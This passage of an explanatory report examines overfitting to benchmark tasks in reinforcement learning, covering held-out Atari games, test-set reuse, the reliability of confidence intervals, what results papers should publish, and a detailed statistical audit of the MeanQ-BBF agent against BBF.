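This design tests a method rather than a trained agent, because the agents start from scratch in each new environment and only the rule carries over. It also makes the development set unusually clear, because the program learned from a known list of environments. In ordinary research, development also draws on a designer's memory of past Atari experiments, whose contents nobody can list. The second stage is also well designed, because it compares the rules on benchmarks that neither had used. ProcGen and DMLab-30 had helped to shape Disco103, so they could no longer be used to test it.

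People still have to make some choices when using a learned rule, such as the size of each agent's network and its learning rate. If researchers choose these anew for each test benchmark, the full method has been tuned to that benchmark even if the rule was learned without it. The same applies to every baseline in the comparison. Learned algorithms also often transfer only to a limited extent, as *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes.

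*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a much narrower development set. The system uses a language model to rewrite parts of a learning algorithm, tests the versions on one task, and keeps the best. It improved on the starting algorithm in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm tested, none of them from Atari. But most of these results come from the same task used to select the winner, and the final choice used the same three seeds as the published score. On one robot task, the winner's three runs scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. Their average is about 141 times the baseline's 6.8, although two runs scored below the baseline.

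The gain also depended on the strength of the starting point. On nine simulated movement tasks, the median gain was about 20% over the team's own version of the algorithm but only 2.6% over stronger public versions. The paper reports that some selected programs also work on tasks not used to find them. Those transfer results are a better guide to whether the search discovers general improvements than the gains on the original tasks, which show what it can do when tuned to a particular task.

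### How held-out games wear out

A game is held out only until someone uses its score to change a method. If a designer tests a new agent on the 29 games and adjusts it because of the results, the 29 become development games. The same thing happens more slowly across a field. Schwarzer and colleagues published which of BBF's components help on the 29, so anyone who builds on BBF starts with some knowledge of those games.

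Statisticians have studied this problem in supervised learning. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) compares two ways of testing k methods on the same n examples. If researchers fix all k methods in advance, the worst-case error from picking among them grows in proportion to √(log k / n). If each method depends on earlier test results, the error can grow roughly as √(k / n). Going from 10 methods to 1,000 multiplies the first error by about 1.7 and the second by 10.

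The n in these formulas is worryingly small for Atari. BBF's held-out group has 29 games, while the image benchmark CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. The formulas don't apply exactly, since games differ far more than randomly drawn images do, but a small test set gives less protection against repeated use.

The evidence from practice is more reassuring than the theory. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets that researchers built for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after years of heavy use of the originals. Scores fell on the new sets, but models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, with little or no sign of overfitting from reuse. BBF's result is similar, in that every agent scored lower but BBF did not clearly lose ground to the baseline.

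Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested a more extreme case, choosing hyperparameters directly on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks and compared this with choosing hyperparameters on a separate validation set. Tuning on the test set inflated the scores by a significant but usually small amount. The rankings hardly changed when they tuned every model that way, but comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on a validation set was unfair.

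This suggests that the ranking of agents on Atari 100k may be more trustworthy than their scores, as long as every agent had a similar amount of tuning on the 26 games. The SimPLe comparison did not meet that condition. The analogy is limited because Fregonara and colleagues drew their validation and test examples from the same pool, so settings that suited one usually suited the other. The best settings for two groups of Atari games can be quite different, as the results for Gopher showed.

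*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a "reusable holdout", which slows overfitting to held-out data by limiting how much researchers learn from each test. It reveals the held-out result, with random noise added, only when that result differs enough from the training result. The paper also shows that neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap prevents this overfitting, because both reuse the same data. With only 29 games, the noise needed for protection would probably hide the gains that researchers want to measure.

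Replacing the test set is more practical for Atari. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, recommends keeping several test sets and turning the old one into a validation set after each round. A group working on Atari 100k could develop on the 26 games, use about half of the other 29 for occasional checks, and leave the rest until the method is final. More games are available after that, since the ALE's designers found 123 suitable ones in 2012 and the usual suite has about 60. Most of the extra games lack standard human scores, but the researchers could instead compare methods on a common scale built from the scores of simple baseline agents.

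## Report a result and audit a published one

A reviewer can carry out the earlier checks only if a paper includes the numbers those checks use. Researchers already have most of these numbers when they write up a result, so publishing them takes little extra work.

### What to publish

| What to publish | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The development games, including those of the methods the new one builds on, and the held-out games | To compare the gain on the two sets of games |
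| For the method and each baseline: the number of configurations, seeds and steps spent on tuning, and the rule for picking the winner | To see whether a longer search could explain the lead |
| The raw score of every run, by game and seed, with the random and human reference scores | To recalculate any summary, interval or group score |
| The environment settings, software versions and all hyperparameters | To repeat the experiment and notice scores that aren't comparable |
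| Several summary scores with intervals, and an interval for the gain over the baseline | To check that the conclusion doesn't depend on one summary or on lucky seeds |
| Scores for groups of games, with the date on which the researchers fixed the groups | To find losses that the average hides, in groups that nobody chose after seeing the results |
| GPU-hours per run for each agent | To judge whether the baseline would do as well with the same computing power |

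Averages can't replace the scores of individual runs. An average of 2,400 points could come from an agent that scored 2,400 in all five runs, or from one that scored 6,000 in two runs and zero in the other three. Agarwal and colleagues released every run from their study of Atari 100k so that other researchers could reanalyse them.

Environment settings matter because the software libraries that connect agents to the ALE have different defaults. Many Atari games give the player several lives. Castro points out that Dopamine and Gymnasium end an episode only when the game is over, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end it whenever the player loses a life. He trained DQN with five seeds per game and found that this setting can change scores a lot. So can how many frames the agent sees at once, how many frames each action repeats for, and whether the agent chooses from all 18 joystick actions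 or only those that have an effect in the game.

Missing details can also distort a comparison with a baseline. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known result in which Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm for controlling simulated robots, beat an older one called DDPG on the HalfCheetah task. They used 30 runs where the original had used five. SAC fell short of its published average until they added 10,000 random steps at the start of training, which were in the released code but not in the paper. Even then, its scores varied more than the published ones. They came closest to the original results by keeping only the best five of the 30 runs, which they call bad practice and did only to reproduce the paper. When neither algorithm had the random start, DDPG with better settings was competitive with SAC and probably better.

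*Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (ITC) presents its baseline more fairly. Its Craftax-classic table gives the baseline's published result, a rerun in the new code, and a second rerun with ITC's hyperparameters. After 500,000 steps, the baseline's return was 48.2% with its own hyperparameters and 54.3% with ITC's, while ITC reached 63.1%. The hyperparameters alone therefore account for 6.1 of the 14.9 points between the first rerun and ITC, and without the second rerun a reader would have credited the whole gain to ITC. After a million steps, the hyperparameters account for only 0.4 of 4.3 points.

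### Castro's recommendations

Castro makes six recommendations, and four of them bear directly on task overfitting.

- Name the games used for tuning and the games used for evaluation. Ideally the two lists should not overlap, and comparisons with other algorithms should use only the evaluation games.
- State the length of the experiment and explain how it fits the research question. Researchers have run Atari experiments of 400,000 frames, 4 million, 40 million, 100 million and 200 million, and Castro suspects that computing budgets explain most of these choices.
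- Report the discount factor used in training and the one used in evaluation. Most agents learn to maximise a total in which later rewards count for less, but papers report the plain game score. BBF even raises its discount factor from 0.97 to 0.997 as it learns after each reset.
- Put less weight on aggregate scores and analyse results game by game.

The first recommendation, if followed strictly, rules out the usual Atari 100k comparison as evidence of general progress, because the designers of nearly every recent method, or of its predecessors, used the same 26 games. The benchmark would still be useful for development.

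The second recommendation matters because a short experiment may favour one style of learning. Patterson and colleagues write that it is unclear whether Atari 100k measures something interesting or simply favours agents that learn more aggressively, for example with higher learning rates. Researchers who claim better sample efficiency can address this by also running their agents for longer, as the designers of BBF did.

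For the game-by-game analysis, Castro suggests asking which games improved, whether they have something in common, whether earlier papers found gains in the same games, and whether the gains persist when the hyperparameters change. He wants researchers to use the answers to test hypotheses about a method instead of claiming that it is superior. His other two recommendations are to explain how the software corresponds to the mathematical description of the problem, and to choose benchmarks that are varied, well understood, easy to extend, and designed by people outside reinforcement-learning research.

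### How far to trust summary scores

Castro also worked with Agarwal on the 2021 paper that recommended better summary scores and described per-game tables as overwhelming beyond a few tasks. The two positions are compatible because they address different risks. An IQM with a good confidence interval indicates whether a gain would hold with new seeds on the same games. A per-game analysis helps show where the gain came from, and therefore whether to expect it elsewhere.

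A more serious objection is that the intervals may be wrong. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested this with eight standard algorithms on 14 small classic environments. They ran each pairing about 334,000 times to estimate its true distribution of scores. They then drew 1,000 simulated experiments at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per pairing, and counted how often the bootstrap intervals missed the true scores.

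They concluded that researchers should not rely on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per pairing. Even with 100 seeds, the average interval was about 0.15 wide on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1, and 0.18 wide when they weighted the environments so that no algorithm could come first merely because the weights suited it. Under that weighting, identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more unless one algorithm did best in every environment.

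Agarwal and colleagues had found that ten runs per game gave good intervals on Atari 100k, but they checked the interval for one agent's IQM or median, measured against fixed human scores. Jordan and colleagues used the mean, which keeps the worst runs, and scored each algorithm relative to the others, whose scores are themselves uncertain. They also required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at the same time. Ten runs may therefore be enough to estimate one agent's IQM but far too few to rank eight agents by their means.

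Jordan and colleagues and Patterson and colleagues both doubt that ranking algorithms is the right goal. Patterson's team argue that there are so many possible problems that showing one algorithm is generally better is infeasible in all but the rarest cases, and that the few environments used for a ranking are a biased sample of those problems. Both groups prefer "scientific testing", meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. Jordan's team examined 144 non-theory reinforcement-learning papers from NeurIPS 2022 and found benchmark comparisons in 91% but scientific tests in only 35%.

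Their own example of a scientific test compares ways of exploring a small maze with two goals. One gives the agent a bonus for unfamiliar actions, and another starts it more often in places it has seldom visited. Besides the reward, they measured how close the agent's estimates came to the best possible values in every location. Over 100 runs, changing the starting points improved behaviour across more of the maze. None of the methods came close to the best values, which gave the researchers a new question to study.

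A test like this can explain a gain in sample efficiency if it isolates the cause, as an ablation does, but a benchmark is still needed to show that the gain exists on Atari. Jordan's team accept a similar division, in which benchmarks are for checking that an idea still works outside a controlled experiment.

### What full reporting costs

Publishing more numbers takes almost no effort, but some of them require extra compute to produce. The table shows the estimated compute for a new method and one baseline, assuming that each needs as much as BBF at a replay ratio of 2. At that ratio, one run takes about 1.25 hours on an A100 GPU, judging by the running times that Schwarzer and colleagues report.

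| Experiment | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents on the 26 games, five seeds | 260 | 325 |
| Both agents on the other 29 games, five seeds | 290 | 363 |
| Both agents on the 26 games with sticky actions | 260 | 325 |
| Three ablations on the 26 games | 390 | 488 |
| Tuning both agents: 25 configurations each, five games, three seeds | 750 | 938 |
| Total | 1,950 | 2,438 |

The whole programme takes 7.5 times as much GPU time as the first row, which is all that many papers report. Tuning takes the largest share. Using 100 seeds instead of five in the first row alone would take 6,500 GPU-hours, more than twice the total for the table. Longer experiments need far more GPU time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on 50 or more games, at the usual 200 million frames, take over 1,000 days of it.

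Patterson and colleagues suggest saving computing time, without weakening the conclusion, by deliberately putting the new method at a disadvantage. In this example, researchers could tune only the baseline and leave the new method at its inherited settings, which would save about 470 GPU-hours. If the new method still wins, its lead is probably an underestimate, but a loss would show little. For groups with little computing power, Schwarzer and colleagues suggest comparing agents after 40,000 steps, which takes BBF about half an A100-hour per run.

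### An audit of MeanQ-BBF

The paper by Feigenbaum and colleagues suits an audit because its appendix gives average scores and standard deviations for all 26 games. Their agent, MeanQ-BBF, combines five BBF learners, each with its own store of past play. It averages the five learners' value estimates to choose actions and to set each learner's training targets, which should cancel some of the individual learners' errors. The paper compares it with BBF and with Scaled BBF, a single network about as large as the five learners together. All three agents use five seeds per game and a replay ratio of 2.

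The choice of games raises no concern, since the paper covers the whole benchmark. It describes the 26 games as needing no advanced exploration, although nine of them are rated hard in the 2016 list of exploration difficulty.

The team did little tuning. They kept BBF's published settings, apart from the components they removed, and took the ensemble size of five unchanged from MeanQ, an earlier method for smaller networks. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from a lucky pick in a long search. However, BBF and MeanQ were both tested on Atari 100k, so all 26 games count as development games.

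The baselines are weaker. Scaled BBF uses settings chosen for a network a fifth as wide, so it may score low only because those settings don't suit a larger network. The team also removed two components of BBF: Double DQN, which uses separate networks to choose an action and to estimate its value, and the target network, a slowly changing copy of the agent's network that steadies learning. Schwarzer and colleagues had found the target network critical for BBF at every replay ratio. MeanQ's designers had shown that averaging several learners can replace it, but in much smaller networks. The team ran no ablations of these removals, so nobody can tell how much of MeanQ-BBF's gain comes from them and how much from the ensemble.

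The next table converts the paper's raw scores to HNS. The last column shows each gain divided by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two five-run averages.

| Game | BBF | MeanQ-BBF | Gain | Gain / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 2.19 | 4.61 | +2.42 | 2.4 |
| Demon Attack | 7.05 | 9.17 | +2.12 | 1.2 |
| Up N Down | 0.67 | 1.80 | +1.12 | 3.4 |
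| Assault | 3.26 | 4.25 | +0.99 | 3.3 |
| Road Runner | 3.34 | 3.68 | +0.35 | 1.2 |
| Chopper Command | 0.43 | 0.77 | +0.34 | 1.1 |
| Crazy Climber | 1.88 | 2.14 | +0.26 | 0.5 |
| Bank Heist | 0.78 | 0.99 | +0.21 | 0.6 |
| Battle Zone | 0.48 | 0.67 | +0.19 | 2.5 |
| Pong | 0.95 | 1.05 | +0.09 | 0.7 |
| Amidar | 0.12 | 0.16 | +0.05 | 2.5 |
| Alien | 0.13 | 0.15 | +0.02 | 1.0 |
| Seaquest | 0.02 | 0.03 | +0.01 | 2.3 |
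| Private Eye | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Boxing | 7.04 | 7.04 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.26 | 0.25 | −0.01 | −0.2 |
| Asterix | 0.34 | 0.32 | −0.02 | −0.3 |
| Freeway | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 | −0.7 |
| Hero | 0.22 | 0.15 | −0.07 | −2.6 |
| Q\*bert | 0.33 | 0.26 | −0.07 | −1.5 |
| Frostbite | 0.55 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.5 |
| Gopher | 0.44 | 0.25 | −0.18 | −1.2 |
| Kung Fu Master | 0.83 | 0.60 | −0.23 | −3.5 |
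| Krull | 5.71 | 5.30 | −0.41 | −0.8 |
| Kangaroo | 1.77 | 0.82 | −0.95 | −1.5 |
| Breakout | 11.71 | 6.38 | −5.33 | −2.9 |

MeanQ-BBF scores higher than BBF in 14 games, lower in 11 and the same in Boxing. The paper claims 15 wins, and rounding in Boxing could explain the difference. It also claims 19 wins over Scaled BBF, but its table shows 17, and rounding can't explain that because no other game is a tie. A fair coin tossed 25 times gives at least 14 heads about a third of the time, so the count of wins over BBF is weak evidence that MeanQ-BBF is better.

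James Bond, Demon Attack, Up N Down and Assault account for 81% of the total gains, and Breakout accounts for 72% of the total losses. Scores differ by more than two standard errors in nine games, six in favour of MeanQ-BBF and three against it. Two equally good agents would differ that much in about two games by chance, so the ensemble probably does improve BBF in some games and worsen it in others. The large gain in Demon Attack could be due to chance. In Kangaroo, MeanQ-BBF's standard deviation (3,205 points) is larger than its average (2,497), so some runs must have done far better than others. This is hard to check because the paper shows individual runs only as box plots.

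The only summary score the paper prints is the IQM. The rest of this table is new calculation from its per-game averages.

| Measure | BBF | Scaled BBF | MeanQ-BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQM (published) | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Mean HNS | 1.97 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| Median HNS | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Games above human level | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean, 13 Agent-Optimal games | 3.12 | 2.11 | 2.98 |
| Mean, 13 Human-Optimal games | 0.82 | 0.49 | 1.03 |
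| Mean, 17 easy-exploration games | 2.83 | 1.79 | 2.88 |
| Mean, 9 hard-exploration games | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

MeanQ-BBF's IQM is 0.12 higher than BBF's, but its mean is only 0.03 higher, with a standard error of about 0.12. Leaving out any one of the four games with the largest gains puts BBF ahead on the mean, while leaving out Breakout raises MeanQ-BBF's lead to 0.24. The paper's random and human reference scores differ slightly from the BBF paper's, but using the BBF paper's scores barely changes the gain.

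The IQM result is more robust. Treating every run as if it had scored its game's average gives IQMs of 0.86 and 0.97, close to the published figures. With that approximation, MeanQ-BBF stays ahead when any one game is left out, although its lead varies from 0.04 to 0.21. The paper shows the IQM's confidence intervals only as shaded areas on a chart and gives no interval for the difference.

The improvement looks narrower in the group scores than in the IQM. Demon Attack accounts for 80% of the gain on Human-Optimal games, and without it the mean rises only from 0.30 to 0.35. On hard-exploration games, MeanQ-BBF gains nothing over BBF, and Scaled BBF has the highest mean. The lack of gain is unsurprising, since averaging value estimates makes them less noisy but doesn't help an agent find rare rewards.

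The paper includes no held-out games or tests with sticky actions, and it reports results for only one training length, so readers cannot calculate how much of the gain carries over. MeanQ-BBF takes 8.11 times as much compute to train as BBF, so testing it on the other 29 games with five seeds would take about 1,500 GPU-hours. Stopping at 40,000 steps would cut that to about 600.

The comparison also leaves out BBF at a higher replay ratio. Raising the ratio from 2 to 8 takes about four times as much computing, roughly half of what the ensemble needs, and Schwarzer and colleagues report an IQM of 1.045 at a ratio of 8, above MeanQ-BBF's 0.96. In James Bond, the ensemble's best game, BBF scored 1,130 points at a ratio of 8, against 630 at a ratio of 2 in the newer paper and 1,293 for MeanQ-BBF. More updates may therefore account for much of the ensemble's apparent gain in that game. The two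 papers used different code and different numbers of seeds, so this comparison is only a rough guide. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect MeanQ-BBF to improve at higher ratios too, but they didn't test this.

A reviewer might conclude that MeanQ-BBF probably has a higher IQM than BBF at a replay ratio of 2, but that the mean and median barely change and the paper gives no evidence that the gain extends beyond the 26 games. Before publication, the team should add a comparison with BBF at equal computing power, ablations of the two removed components, and results on held-out games, and should correct the count of wins over Scaled BBF. Until then, they should claim only a modest improvement on Atari 100k that takes a lot of computing power, not a general gain in sample efficiency.
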